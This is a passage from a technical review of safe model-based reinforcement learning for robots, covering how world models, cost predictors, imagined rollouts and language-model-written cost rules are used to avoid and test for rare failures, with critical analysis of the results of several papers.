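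The tested version lacks this guarantee because it averages over an ensemble instead of planning for the worst prediction. Planning for the worst prediction made the agent too cautious and harmed its exploration. The agent repeatedly collected a real episode, retrained the ensemble, and trained its policy on a mixture of real steps and ten-step imagined rollouts. It estimated $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ from the data and updated $C$ as they changed.

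The tests used four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a half-cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. A violation meant falling over or, for the half-cheetah, touching the ground with its head. Over five runs per method, SMBPO's returns were similar to or better than those of four safe methods without a world model, including the safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues, and it had a fraction of their violations. The same agent with $C=0$ learned about as quickly but had more violations, so the world model alone did not make the agent safe. In a separate test, larger values of $C$ reduced violations further but slowed learning.

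The engineer's test for unsafe states works on imagined states as well as real ones. SMBPO can therefore detect a fall in an imagined rollout even if the robot has never fallen, provided the world model predicts the fall correctly.

### Learning the cost inside the world model

A robot that sees only through a camera has no list of positions and angles to which an engineer could apply a test for falling. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, replaced the test with a learned cost predictor inside the world model. Separate parts of the network, called heads, use the compressed latent state to predict the observation, the reward and the cost. The training loss includes the term

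$$-\beta_c\ln C_\phi(c_t\mid s_t),$$

where $C_\phi(c_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the cost head gave to the recorded cost and $\beta_c$ sets the weight of the term. Errors in the cost prediction therefore adjust the compression too, which encourages it to preserve details about hazards. It can still lose some of them, and in Huang and colleagues' tests the size of the latent state greatly affected how far the agent could reduce its cost. The labels came from the benchmark's hand-designed costs.

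One version of SafeDreamer plans before every action. Its planner resembles the robust cross-entropy method of Liu and colleagues, except that some sampled action sequences come from a policy trained only for reward. To compare a short plan with the budget for a whole episode, the planner multiplies the plan's average predicted cost per step by the episode length. Without discounting, a 15-step plan with a total predicted cost of 0.3 would correspond to a cost of 20 over 1,000 steps.

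If enough sequences are within the budget, the planner bases its next round of sampling on those with the highest estimated reward, which includes a learned estimate of the reward after the plan ends. Otherwise, it uses those with the lowest predicted cost. The robot carries out only the first action of the final plan, then plans again.

Another version trains the policy on 15-step imagined rollouts, so the robot doesn't need to plan while it is moving. A cost critic, a safety critic inside the world model, estimates the cost beyond the fifteenth step. On five image-based tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with five runs of two million steps each, this version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier agent with a world model, and reduced the cost by 94.3%.

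The planning version earned more reward on a task with moving obstacles, perhaps because it could respond to their latest positions. The trained policy did better on a box-pushing task, where the best strategy was to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box. The planner had trouble finding this strategy with a limited number of short plans.

One rival method planned with the true simulator, so its predictions contained no model error, but it still struggled to avoid the moving obstacles. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its limited planning horizon and the lack of a cost critic to estimate costs beyond it. An accurate world model is therefore not enough if the agent looks only a short way ahead.

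### How far ahead to look

Longer rollouts are less accurate because each prediction becomes the input to the next one. Suppose every prediction adds an error of $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by a factor $g$. After $H$ steps, the error is

$$\varepsilon\big(1+g+\dots+g^{H-1}\big)=\varepsilon\,\frac{g^H-1}{g-1}.$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ centimetre and $g=1.1$, the robot's predicted position is off by 16 centimetres after ten steps and by more than 11 metres after 50. With $g=1$, errors add up without growing, and the prediction is off by 10 centimetres after ten steps and 50 centimetres after 50. Researchers call this build-up compounding error. Real errors can grow faster than the formula suggests, because a wrong prediction may lead to an imagined state unlike any in the training data, where the next prediction is worse.

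A short horizon avoids much of this error but misses slow hazards. For example, a rollout would need 212 steps to connect the delivery robot's fall with its choice of corridor. A safety critic can estimate the cost beyond the end of a short rollout, but then the critic's errors affect the prediction. These errors can also compound, because training adjusts each of the critic's estimates towards a later one.

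Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, let the horizon vary with the reliability of the world model. At each imagined step, their algorithm calculates the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another, between the predictions of every pair of networks in an ensemble. It averages these values to get the disagreement $D$ and continues the rollout only while the running total stays within a limit:

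$$\sum_{t=0}^{h}D(s_t,a_t)\le d_H.$$

With a limit of $d_H=0.3$, the algorithm could make 15 predictions in a familiar corridor where $D=0.02$ at each step, but only three on new carpet where $D=0.1$. Since a suitable limit is hard to guess, Zanger and colleagues suggest training the ensemble on a small initial dataset, choosing a starting horizon and setting $d_H$ to the disagreement that accumulates over that horizon. They also use a larger share of real steps in policy training when average disagreement is high.

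The cost function was again hand-designed, and the algorithm calculated imagined costs directly from it. In one test, a four-legged robot had to run without coming too close to walls that it could knock over. The agent accumulated a cost of about 18,000 before it had a policy that met both the cost limit and a target return, while three constrained methods without a world model accumulated between 385,000 and 527,000. On a half-cheetah task with a moving obstacle, the figure was 58,000 for the agent and 100,000 to 515,000 for the other methods. The other methods had only two runs each, and the new agent stayed within the cost limit slightly less consistently during training, but the gap on the first task is too large for these problems to explain easily.

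Zanger and colleagues also tried fixed schedules that gradually increased the horizon from 3 to 15 steps or from 5 to 25. Both did worse than the variable horizon, and the value estimates often deteriorated, sometimes permanently. In preliminary tests on Safety Gym, however, the full algorithm performed poorly, partly because the robots there can't observe everything that affects the next state.

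When a rollout ends early, the cost predictor also never scores the later steps. If the networks disagree about what happens at the open edge of the loading bay, the rollout stops before the edge, and the agent gets no warning of the drop. Everything beyond that point depends on the critic, which has no data on the drop either. A safety filter can instead treat high uncertainty as a danger.

Latyshev and colleagues keep the imagined plan but check it against the policy before using it. Their planner scores each imagined step with several cost models and uses the highest score. For the five classifiers that disagreed earlier, it would use the highest output, 0.41, instead of the average, 0.10. The planner also adds an estimate of the cost after the plan ends. A plan is eligible only if it does at least as well on both reward and cost as the average of the sequences the policy would produce.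 The agent then takes the plan's first action only if that action's estimated long-term reward is no lower than that of the policy's action and its estimated long-term cost is no higher. This final check helps when the planner is less accurate than the policy, but not when the long-term estimates are wrong, because it uses them to judge both actions.

### Safe subgoals and one imagined step

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) presents ITES, which divides a long task into short ones so that the world model only has to predict a short way ahead. A high-level policy chooses a nearby position as a subgoal, and a low-level policy moves the robot there. In the experiments, the subgoals were about ten steps away.

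ITES trains a cost model that estimates the chance that a given position is safe. Its replay buffer contains a balanced mix of safe and unsafe states. In a warm start before the main training, the robot takes 30,000 random steps, and both the cost model and the world model train on the resulting data for 100 passes. In a maze task, the cost model could identify 20–30% of the hazardous states after the warm start, and it needed about 500,000 steps of training to become competent.

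Gorbov and colleagues based the second figure on the cost model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, measured on 30,000 steps from a random policy. A trained robot visits different parts of the maze from one acting at random, so the score doesn't show how many hazards the cost model would catch on the trained robot's path. The robot observes its own position and movements but not the walls, so the cost model must learn where the hazards are in this particular maze. That knowledge wouldn't carry over to a different layout.

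The high-level policy favours subgoals that the cost model predicts to be safe. On its own, this rule sometimes led it to choose a position that was safe but hard for the low-level policy to reach because it was behind an obstacle. For the delivery robot, this might be a spot on the far side of the open stairwell. ITES therefore adds a critic, with an adaptive penalty factor, that estimates the cost from choosing the subgoal until the end of the episode.

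Even a well-chosen subgoal doesn't make the journey safe, because the robot may accelerate too hard on the way. To train the low-level policy, ITES picks a number $n$ at random between 1 and $k-1$, where $k$ is the number of steps between subgoals. It runs the world model for $n$ steps and scores only the final state. The policy then minimises

$$-Q(s,a,s_g)-\beta\,p_{\text{safe}}(s_n),$$

where $Q$ estimates how well the action serves the subgoal $s_g$, $p_{\text{safe}}$ is the cost model's output and $\beta$ is a weight that the engineers choose.

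Because every step is equally likely to be picked, the expected score equals the average over the rollout. Suppose eight of nine imagined states have a safety estimate of 1 and the other has an estimate of 0. Each update has a one-in-nine chance of scoring the unsafe state, so the chance of scoring it at least once in 50 updates is more than 99%. The average is about 0.89, so a path with one certain violation gets the same expected score as a path on which every state is 89% likely to be safe. Averaging is reasonable when each unsafe step does a small amount of harm, but less so for a fall, where one step is enough to end the trip.

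Gorbov and colleagues also tried adding up the costs of all the imagined states, but this made training less stable and the robot less safe. They say this is because the total includes states far along the rollout, where prediction errors have accumulated. They also say that summing the costs made the gradients, which determine how much training changes the policy, grow out of control over 10 to 20 steps. To work out how the first action affects the tenth state, training multiplies the sensitivities of all the predictions in between. If each prediction multiplies a small change by 1.5, the change is about 58 times as large after ten steps.

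Some of the benefit may have come from a smaller safety term rather than from scoring a single step. If the total covers the same steps as the random choice, the total's expected gradient is just $k-1$ times as large, and a smaller $\beta$ would cancel the difference.

Gorbov and colleagues tested ITES on two mazes with a four-legged robot and on a task in which a robot arm pushes an object to a target. In the mazes, every step too close to a wall had a cost of 1. The arm's task added a cost of 1 whenever the object was in a danger zone. The table gives averages over five runs. "Best rival" means the method other than ITES with the highest success rate.

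| Task | Cost limit | ITES: success, cost | SafeDreamer: success, cost | Best rival: success, cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88%, 15.2 | 0%, 13.0 | 38%, 83.6 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35%, 183 | 0%, 216.3 | 5%, 154 |
| Pushing | 25 | 42%, 12.8 | 0%, 6.7 | 5%, 54.7 |

Several competing methods had a low cost in the C-shaped maze mainly because the robot stayed where it was. To get around a wall, the robot has to move away from the goal for a while, and policies without subgoals failed to learn this.

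The large differences in success mostly come from the use of subgoals. A fairer way to test the safety components is to compare ITES with a hierarchical agent that Gorbov and colleagues built using the same subgoal method but an adaptive penalty instead of imagined rollouts. In the C-shaped maze, the two agents succeeded about equally often, but ITES had 42% lower cost. A version without the high-level policy, which relied only on ten-step imagined rollouts, had a much higher cost on a Safety Gym task. Its rollouts couldn't be extended because the world model's predictions diverged at longer horizons.

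ITES may have exceeded its cost budget in at least one run on the C-shaped maze, although the paper reports that it consistently met the budget across runs. The mean cost there is 15.2, with a spread of 17.3. Five values between 0 and the limit of 25 with that mean can't have a standard deviation above about 14, so at least one run exceeded the limit if 17.3 is the standard deviation across runs.

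On two standard Safety Gym navigation tasks with a cost limit of 40, ITES earned rewards of 19.6 and 18.3, compared with 12 and 6.6 for SafeDreamer. Its costs were 32.8 and 21.7, while SafeDreamer's were 10.3 and 0. ITES earns more reward when some violations are allowed, but an engineer who wants none would have more reason to choose SafeDreamer.

### Predicting contact for a robot arm

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies imagined rollouts to a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. The world model is a video generator that predicts the next eight frames and their latent states from the current image and eight proposed movements. The policy then proposes the next eight movements from there.

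A small network called the safety head uses the current latent state and the eight proposed movements to predict the chance that the robot will touch an obstacle at each of the eight steps. Another network estimates from the predicted frames whether the robot has completed the task. The method averages the 16 highest contact probabilities in a rollout, because a brief collision in a long rollout would not stand out in ITES's average or a simple sum. If a 240-step rollout has a contact probability of 0.9 on 16 steps and 0.01 on the rest, the average over all the steps is about 0.07, but the average of the highest 16 is 0.9.

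For each starting image and instruction, the policy produces 16 imagined trajectories. Let $r_i$ be the task score of trajectory $i$ and $c_i$ its cost. Training makes the actions of a trajectory more likely in proportion to

$$\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}-\eta\,\frac{c_i-\bar c}{\sigma_c},$$

where the averages and standard deviations are over the 16 trajectories. The penalty factor $\eta$ adapts during training, with a budget of 0.2 for the average cost. Training compares the trajectories with one another, so it doesn't need a separate safety critic.

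For each group of four tasks, *SafeDojo* used 750 simulated trajectories with a collision and 750 without, so its safety head had many collisions to learn from. The policy then trained entirely in imagination, without collecting further unsafe trajectories. By comparison, one policy trained with SafeVLA, a constrained method without a world model, collected 4,282 unsafe trajectories in the simulator. To adapt to a real robot, *SafeDojo* added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no real collisions.

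The main measure was safe success, the share of episodes in which the robot completed the task without touching an obstacle. With obstacles placed near the target, as in training, SafeDojo succeeded safely in 53.25% of episodes, compared with 45.00% for SafeVLA. With obstacles further away on the robot's path, a layout absent from training, SafeDojo scored 49.62% and SafeVLA 49.50%. Judging by the individual scores, there were probably 50 episodes on each of 16 tasks, which would make the second gap a single episode. The results therefore suggest that SafeDojo does better on familiar obstacle layouts, but not that it generalises better to new ones.

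The difference was larger on a real robot, where each method had ten trials on each of five tasks. SafeDojo safely completed 35 of its 50 trials (70%), and SafeVLA completed 18 (36%). Another method, which trained in a world model without a safety constraint, completed 66% of trials but only 22% without contact. Training on imagined rollouts improved that robot's skill at the tasks but did not teach it to avoid obstacles.

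In further tests on a single simulated task, removing the safety head reduced safe success from 48% to 38%. Giving the head the predicted state after each movement, in addition to the robot's current situation and proposed movements, raised safe success only to 50%, while overall task success fell from 60% to 58%. When the head received only the predicted states, safe success fell to 36%. The current situation and proposed movements already contained most of the useful information, and errors in the predicted states may have cancelled much of the benefit of adding them.

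On held-out data, the safety head scored a step with contact higher than a step without contact 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the group of tasks. It did worst on the group with the longest tasks. The training procedure occasionally froze the input video to make the world model more tolerant of its own errors, but errors in the video still build up from one set of eight movements to the next. The engineers also had to choose the starting value of $\eta$ by hand, and it had a large effect. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.6 reduced safe success from 58% to 26% on the same single task.

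### Hazards that the cost predictor never learned

A cost predictor that wrongly rates the loading bay as safe will also rate it as safe in imagined rollouts. Suppose the engineers run 100,000 imagined rollouts through the bay, some go over the open edge, and the cost predictor outputs 0.001 for every state. The policy then trains on 100,000 apparently safe crossings and may learn to drive even closer to the edge.

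If every cost model outputs 0.001, increasing the penalty or taking the highest of their scores doesn't help. The world model may also be wrong. If the robot has never gone over an edge in the bay, the data contain no example of the drop, and the world model may predict that the robot keeps rolling at floor level. Even if the world model predicted 80% of falls, a cost predictor that recognised a quarter of those would catch only 20% of all falls.

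ITES had a similar problem after its warm start. Its cost model missed 70–80% of the hazardous states in the maze, so an imagined path through most of the danger zone would have looked safe. The model improved because the simulated robot kept taking actual steps in the maze and collecting new labels, including costs for steps too close to a wall. Getting too close to a wall does little harm, but for a drop that would break the robot, synthesised unsafe data are a safer source of examples.

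The engineer's test in SMBPO doesn't depend on past falls, so it would catch the first imagined fall in the bay if the world model predicted it. But the test covers only the hazards the engineer thought to include. SafeDojo's labels have a similar gap because they record only contact with obstacles. If the arm tips a cup of coffee over a laptop without touching an obstacle, the label is 0, and the safety head is trained to predict that the movement is safe.

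## Obtaining unsafe examples without more accidents

Engineers can get more unsafe examples by reusing the failures of weaker agents, which fail far more often. They can also have a world model generate imaginary accidents and label them with a written rule.

### Borrowing failures from weaker agents

Training usually leaves a long record of an agent's earlier versions, which fail more often. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) used such records to test finished agents. One agent, a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing from a random starting pose, fell about once in 110,000 episodes after about 300,000 episodes of training. Testing it on random poses would have taken more than 300,000 further episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, and a failure predictor needs many falls to learn from.

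The continuation approach trains the predictor on data from earlier versions of the agent. The predictor estimates $f(x,\theta)$, the chance of failure from starting situation $x$, where $\theta$ describes the version by how far training had progressed and how much random noise it added to its actions. The data came from the last 200,000 episodes of the agent's training, which excluded the early period when the agent fell very often.

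To see why this can work, suppose $f(x,\theta)=g(x)\,h(\theta)$, where $g$ measures how hard the situation is and $h$ measures how prone to failure the version is. A version that fails 100 times as often provides 100 times as many failures for learning $g$. The predictor may badly misjudge $h$ for the final agent, but that error multiplies every score by the same factor, so the situations are still ranked in the same order.

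Uesato and colleagues searched for falls by drawing 10,000 random poses, running the agent from the one with the highest score, and repeating this with new poses until the agent fell. They did the same in a driving simulator with 1,000 track shapes at a time. The table gives medians over five agents.

| Task | Episodes to find a failure, random testing | Episodes with the predictor |
|---|---:|---:|
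| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

A simpler option is to rerun the final agent in every situation where an earlier version failed. On the humanoid, this typically took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, but for one of the five agents it never found any. *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (2022) likewise notes that a well-trained agent generally passes such a replay because it has learned from those failures. A predictor can also score situations that no version has encountered.

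### Correcting for the choice of tests

Testing mostly hard situations makes an agent look worse than it is. Importance weighting corrects for this by counting each failure according to how common its situation is in normal use:

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{test}}(x_i)}\,c_i.$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if test $i$ ended in failure and 0 otherwise, $p_{\text{use}}(x)$ is how often situation $x$ occurs in normal use, and $p_{\text{test}}(x)$ is how often the testers choose it. On average, the two $p_{\text{test}}$ factors cancel, so $\hat p$ is unbiased however poor the predictor is, as long as the testers have some chance of choosing each situation in which the agent could fail.

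Suppose the floor by the stairs is wet on 1% of the delivery robot's trips. The robot falls on 1% of those trips and never falls on a dry floor, so it falls once in 10,000 trips overall. The engineers run 2,000 test trips in a simulator, half of them with a wet floor. To correct for the extra wet trips, they give each one a weight of $0.01/0.5=0.02$. They see about ten falls, so their estimate is about $10\times0.02/2{,}000$, or 1 in 10,000. With 2,000 ordinary trips, they would have had an 82% chance of seeing no falls at all.

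The estimate varies least when

$$p_{\text{test}}(x)\propto p_{\text{use}}(x)\sqrt{f(x)}.$$

If one situation is 100 times as likely to cause a failure as another, the testers should oversample it tenfold relative to the other. To do this, they draw situations as they ordinarily occur and keep each one with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$.

Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes it took to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. Their method reduced the number from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid and from 11,000 to 750 for the driving agent. These savings are smaller than those for finding a single failure, because the estimate has to cover every way the agent fails. The method also helped to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid. After 500,000 random test episodes, 36 versions had never fallen, so random testing couldn't rank those 36. Choosing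 by the weighted estimates gave a version more than three times as reliable as the expected result of choosing by random testing.

An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many tests, but the engineers run only one, and its result can be far from the true rate. Suppose half of the robot's falls happen on dry floors, for a reason that the predictor missed. The 1,000 dry test trips have only about a 5% chance of including such a fall. In 19 tests out of 20, the engineers will see only falls on wet floors, and their estimate will be about half the true rate. In the remaining test, a single dry fall with a weight of 1.98 will push the estimate to about ten times the true rate. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary random tests alongside the weighted ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing, and using the ordinary estimate if it includes several failures.

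### Whether old failures predict new ones

The approach assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. If early versions of the robot fell because they turned too fast, but the final version falls only when a wheel sticks, the predictor will direct the engineers to the wrong trips. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is not enough in such cases.

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, also trained a classifier on failures from an agent's training. Their tool changes a situation step by step to raise its predicted chance of failure, rather than drawing situations at random. In tests on a parking task, a humanoid and a self-driving car, it found 50% more failures than the 2018 sampling method.

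Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on the assumption in *DreamTest*. They reran most of the situations in the training logs for versions of the same three tasks. The percentages below are calculated from their counts, assuming the rerun situations contained the same share of failures as the full logs.

| Task | Old failures that failed again | Old passes that now failed |
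|---|---:|---:|
| Parking | 40% | 0.5% |
| Humanoid | 41% | 4% |
| Driving | 62% | 6% |

On two of the tasks, most of the old failures had disappeared, but the final agent was still about ten times as likely to fail where an earlier version had failed, and nearly 90 times as likely on the parking task. This supports using old failures to rank situations, but not as current labels. More than half of the final humanoid's failures were in situations where an earlier version had passed. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since agents often add noise to their actions during training.

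### A cost function written by a language model

Weaker agents still have to fail to produce unsafe examples, and a robot that breaks when it falls can't supply thousands of falls. Xue and colleagues' method, PROCO, learns from a fixed record with no unsafe steps. It learns about danger mainly from a sentence that states what counts as unsafe. It uses up to 100 separate unsafe steps, if they exist, only to check its cost function.

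A language model receives this sentence, a description of the robot's observations, and an instruction to be a little more cautious than the rule requires. It writes a short program that outputs 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one. The program should flag all 100 unsafe steps and between 10% and 30% of the safe record. If it doesn't, the model gets the results as feedback and tries again, with at most ten queries. If every attempt fails, PROCO uses the program that came closest, giving priority to catching the unsafe steps.

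In one task, a robot pushes a box past hazards and pillars. The rule forbids coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard or touching a pillar. The first program used distances of 0.30 metres for hazards and 0.45 for pillars, and flagged only 2% of the safe record. After feedback, the language model raised the distances to 0.60 and 0.75 metres, which flagged 40%. It then settled on 0.45 and 0.60.

The unsafe steps helped expose another problem, with a walking robot whose speed limit was about 2.34. A program with a threshold 5% below the limit caught only 98 of the 100 unsafe steps. The observation gives the speed at the end of each step, so it can miss a higher speed during the step. The language model lowered the threshold to 10% and then 15% below the limit.

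People still write the sentence, describe the observations and choose the 10–30% range, so it is debatable how far this replaces hand design. The program can use only what the robot observes, so it can't apply a rule about wet floors without a moisture sensor. PROCO doesn't work with camera images, because vision-language models can't yet write accurate enough cost functions for them, and asking a model to judge every image would take too many resources.

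### Turning the rule into unsafe examples

PROCO trains seven networks on the safe record to predict the next state and keeps the five most accurate. It then draws 50,000 recorded states, lets the policy choose an action in each, adds noise to the action and predicts the result. It does this ten times in each round of data generation. Researchers call these predictions branched rollouts because each one starts from a recorded state. PROCO keeps only the rollouts that contain a violation, and counts a predicted state as a violation if the program flags any of the five networks' predictions.

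These imagined violations train a safety critic that estimates the worst moment on the path ahead. Let $h(s)$ be 1 if the program flags state $s$ and $-1$ if not. For imagined steps, the update is

$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\ \max_{s'\in\hat T(s,a)}V_h(s')\Big\},$$

where $\hat T(s,a)$ is the set of next states that the five networks predict and $V_h(s')$ is the estimated value of the safest action in $s'$. If four networks predict that the robot will stop before the stairs and the fifth predicts that it will go over, the update uses the fifth prediction. For recorded steps, it uses the next state that actually occurred.

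A positive value marks a state as infeasible. If a violation is certain in $k$ steps, the value is at least $-1+2\gamma^k$. This bound is positive for up to 68 steps at $\gamma=0.99$ but only six at $\gamma=0.9$, so the discount factor has to be high enough for the critic to detect a violation $k$ steps ahead.

### Why a wider danger zone needs a shorter rollout

In the earlier wet-floor example, the braking robot covers the last metre to the edge in ten steps. If the danger zone begins half a metre before the edge, the robot enters it on the fourth step, so a four-step rollout is enough to show the robot entering the zone. With the compounding error from the earlier example, the predicted position is off by about 5 centimetres after four steps and 16 after ten.

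Xue and colleagues make this argument precise with a lower bound on the critic's value in an infeasible state:

$$Q_h(s,a)\ge(1-\gamma^t)\,h_{\min}+\gamma^t\,\mathbb E[h(s_t)]-\gamma^t\,t\,K\delta.$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps until the violation, $\delta$ is the largest expected error of the world model per step, and $K$ converts that error into an error in $h$. If a violation is certain to happen, $\gamma=0.99$ and $K\delta=0.2$, the bound at $t=4$ is about 0.15, which guarantees that the critic classifies the state as infeasible. At $t=10$, the bound is $-1$, the lowest possible value, so it no longer guarantees this.

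The wider zone also keeps the rollouts closer to the recorded states. A record without accidents has no data from beyond the edge of the stairs, but the zone should cover 10–30% of the recorded states, so the world model has training data from inside it.

However, the critic now predicts entry into the wider zone rather than a fall, so a robot that could safely stand 40 centimetres from the stairs will treat that position as a violation.

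### Results on 17 tasks

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 12 navigation tasks and five speed-limit tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, after removing every unsafe step from the training records. They added it to three existing algorithms that learn from fixed records: FISOR, CAPS and LSPC. The table gives averages over all tasks, with three runs per task. Rewards are scaled so that 0 is the lowest return in the training records and 1 is the highest. Cost is the average number of violations per episode divided by 10. A cost of 1 or less counts as safe, so a "safe" agent may average up to ten violations per episode.

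| Algorithm | Cost alone | Cost with PROCO | Reward alone | Reward with PROCO | Safe tasks alone | Safe tasks with PROCO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FISOR | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0 | 15 |
| CAPS | 4.96 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 1 | 12 |
| LSPC | 6.99 | 1.44 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 2 | 8 |

Simply imitating the recorded actions resulted in a cost of 4.44 and wasn't safe on any task, even though every recorded action had been safe. Two other algorithms had costs of 7.84 and 12.55.

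The paper reports safety improvements of 427% to 1,011%, but these figures are differences in scaled cost multiplied by 100. In relative terms, PROCO reduced the cost by 79% to 94%. It also reduced the reward by half or more. On one of the box-pushing tasks, FISOR with PROCO had a cost of 0.04 and a reward of 0.01, so it was very safe but earned about as little reward as the worst recorded episode. It did better on two of the speed-limit tasks, with no violations and rewards of about 0.5.

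The comparison also gives PROCO an advantage, because the other algorithms received neither the verbal rule nor the 100 unsafe steps. The ablations, all of which use FISOR, remove or change one part at a time, so they give a better idea of what each part contributes.

| Version | Cost | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full PROCO, one-step rollouts | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| No rollouts | 1.27 | 0.19 |
| No instruction to be cautious | 1.51 | 0.17 |
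| No checks on the program | 1.45 | 0.15 |
| No relabelling of the safe record | 1.01 | 0.17 |
| No noise in the imagined actions | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Imagined steps also train reward and policy | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Five-step rollouts | 4.41 | 0.15 |

The version without rollouts uses the program only to relabel the safe record, which reduces FISOR's cost from 10.70 to 1.27. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the written rule. Adding the rollouts halves the remaining cost. Xue and colleagues did not test a version without any language-model cost, but it would have no unsafe labels and would be much like FISOR alone.

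Longer rollouts did more harm than good on the navigation tasks, where the world model is less accurate. On one task, lengthening the rollouts from one step to five raised the cost from 0.99 to 13.28. With one-step rollouts, the critic learns about more distant danger by passing values backwards along recorded steps.

The average cost varied somewhat with the language model, from 0.60 with o4-mini and 0.61 with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.97 with DeepSeek R1. More rounds of feedback helped on average, but not on every task. On one task, the cost was 1.19 with no feedback, 3.77 with up to five rounds and 0.04 with up to ten, so small differences between versions on a single task mean little.

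PROCO still helped when the record contained some accidents. With 10% of the available unsafe data, adding PROCO to FISOR lowered the cost from about 7 to about 0.75. With all of the unsafe data, PROCO still lowered the cost but also reduced the reward somewhat, so whether to use it depended on how much safety the engineers wanted.

### What the theorems assume

One of PROCO's theorems guarantees that the critic recognises every infeasible state, provided $\gamma$ is high enough. Like SMBPO's analysis, it assumes that an infeasible state leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps and that the predictions always include the true next state. Xue and colleagues concede that the second assumption rarely holds. The proof also follows every network's prediction at every step. With five networks and ten steps, that means $5^{10}$ (nearly ten million) paths from each starting state, far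 more than the algorithm generates.

The lower bound used above replaces perfect coverage with a limit $\delta$ on the model's error. This limit has to hold along the whole path to the violation, including where a safe record has few or no examples and the engineers can't measure the error. The paper defines $\delta$ with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, but the proof depends on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For small errors, this distance can be much larger than the divergence. Correcting this weakens the bound, but shorter rollouts still help.

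According to another theorem, adding PROCO won't make a policy less safe by lowering the critic's estimates of danger, however inaccurate the world model is. The theorem covers the critic's values in recorded states, not how the policy behaves outside them. Its proof also treats each of these values as a quantile, which depends only on how the data points rank, but training fits an expectile, which also depends on their sizes. In the experiments, some policies became less safe. On the walking task, PROCO raised LSPC's cost from 0 to 2.08 and CAPS's from 0.39 to 2.83.

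### Accidents that could not happen

Keeping only rollouts with violations also selects for the world model's mistakes. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts that the robot falls over the edge in one prediction out of 1,000. A round of 500,000 imagined steps then contains about 500 impossible falls, and PROCO keeps them all. If the round also contains 500 realistic falls, half of the synthetic accidents could never occur. Counting a violation when any of five networks predicts one makes this worse. If each network wrongly predicts a violation on 1% of steps, independently of the others, at least one does so on about 5%.

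False accidents should mostly make the robot too cautious, since PROCO uses them only to train the safety critic. But they can do other damage. In the experiment with five-step rollouts, the cost rose sevenfold while the reward barely changed, which Xue and colleagues attribute to model errors that disrupted learning. The world model can also miss real accidents. If it predicts that the robot stops when it would really slide over the edge, PROCO discards that rollout as safe, so the error never appears in the synthetic data.

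Xu and colleagues provide some evidence of how often failures predicted by a world model actually occur. They trained a world model on an agent's training log, used it to predict how each new test would unfold, and ran the 50 tests with the highest predicted chance of failure. On average, 21.5 of the 50 led to new failures for a humanoid agent and 12.2 for a driving agent. The best methods that predicted failure directly from the starting situation found 17.6 and 6.8, although the difference for the humanoid could be due to chance. The world model was useful for choosing tests, but more than half of the tests it ranked highest did not produce a new failure.

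A tester wastes one episode checking a false prediction, but PROCO trains on its imagined violations without checking them. Engineers with a good simulator could replay a sample of these violations to see how many really happen, but they could also let the robot fall in the simulator and train on those falls instead.

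## Keeping behaviour where the model is reliable

Synthetic accidents are only as realistic as the world model that generates them. Some researchers therefore limit what the agent may do where the model's predictions are uncertain. A pessimistic constraint requires the policy to stay within the cost budget even under a deliberately high estimate of its cost. A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces those that seem likely to lead to failure. It can also count entering a region where the model is unreliable as a failure.

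Suppose five world models estimate how many falls per trip the delivery robot would have on a new route. The estimates are 0.002, 0.003, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.030, and the budget is 0.01. The average, 0.0082, is within the budget, but the highest estimate is three times the budget, so a pessimistic constraint rules the route out. If more data brings all five estimates below 0.01, the robot may use the route.

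### Pessimistic about safety, optimistic about exploration

ActSafe, which As, Sukhija and colleagues introduced in *ACTSAFE* (2025), uses uncertainty both to limit the agent and to decide where it should go next. After $n$ training episodes, a statistical model gives a mean prediction $\mu_n$ of the next state and a standard deviation $\sigma_n$ that measures epistemic uncertainty. A function $f$ counts as a plausible world model if every part $j$ of its prediction satisfies

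$$|f_j(s,a)-\mu_{n,j}(s,a)|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_{n,j}(s,a)$$

for all states and actions, where $\beta_n$ sets how wide the range is. Suppose one step of the model covers a whole braking manoeuvre, the mean stopping distance is 1.00 metre, the standard deviation is 0.05 and $\beta_n=3$. Plausible models then predict anything from 0.85 to 1.15 metres. If the robot starts to brake 1.1 metres from the stairs, it stops in time under the mean prediction but goes over the edge under some of the plausible ones.

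ActSafe judges each policy by its worst plausible model. If $\mathcal M_n$ is the set of plausible models and $J_c(\pi,f)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ under model $f$, the pessimistic cost is

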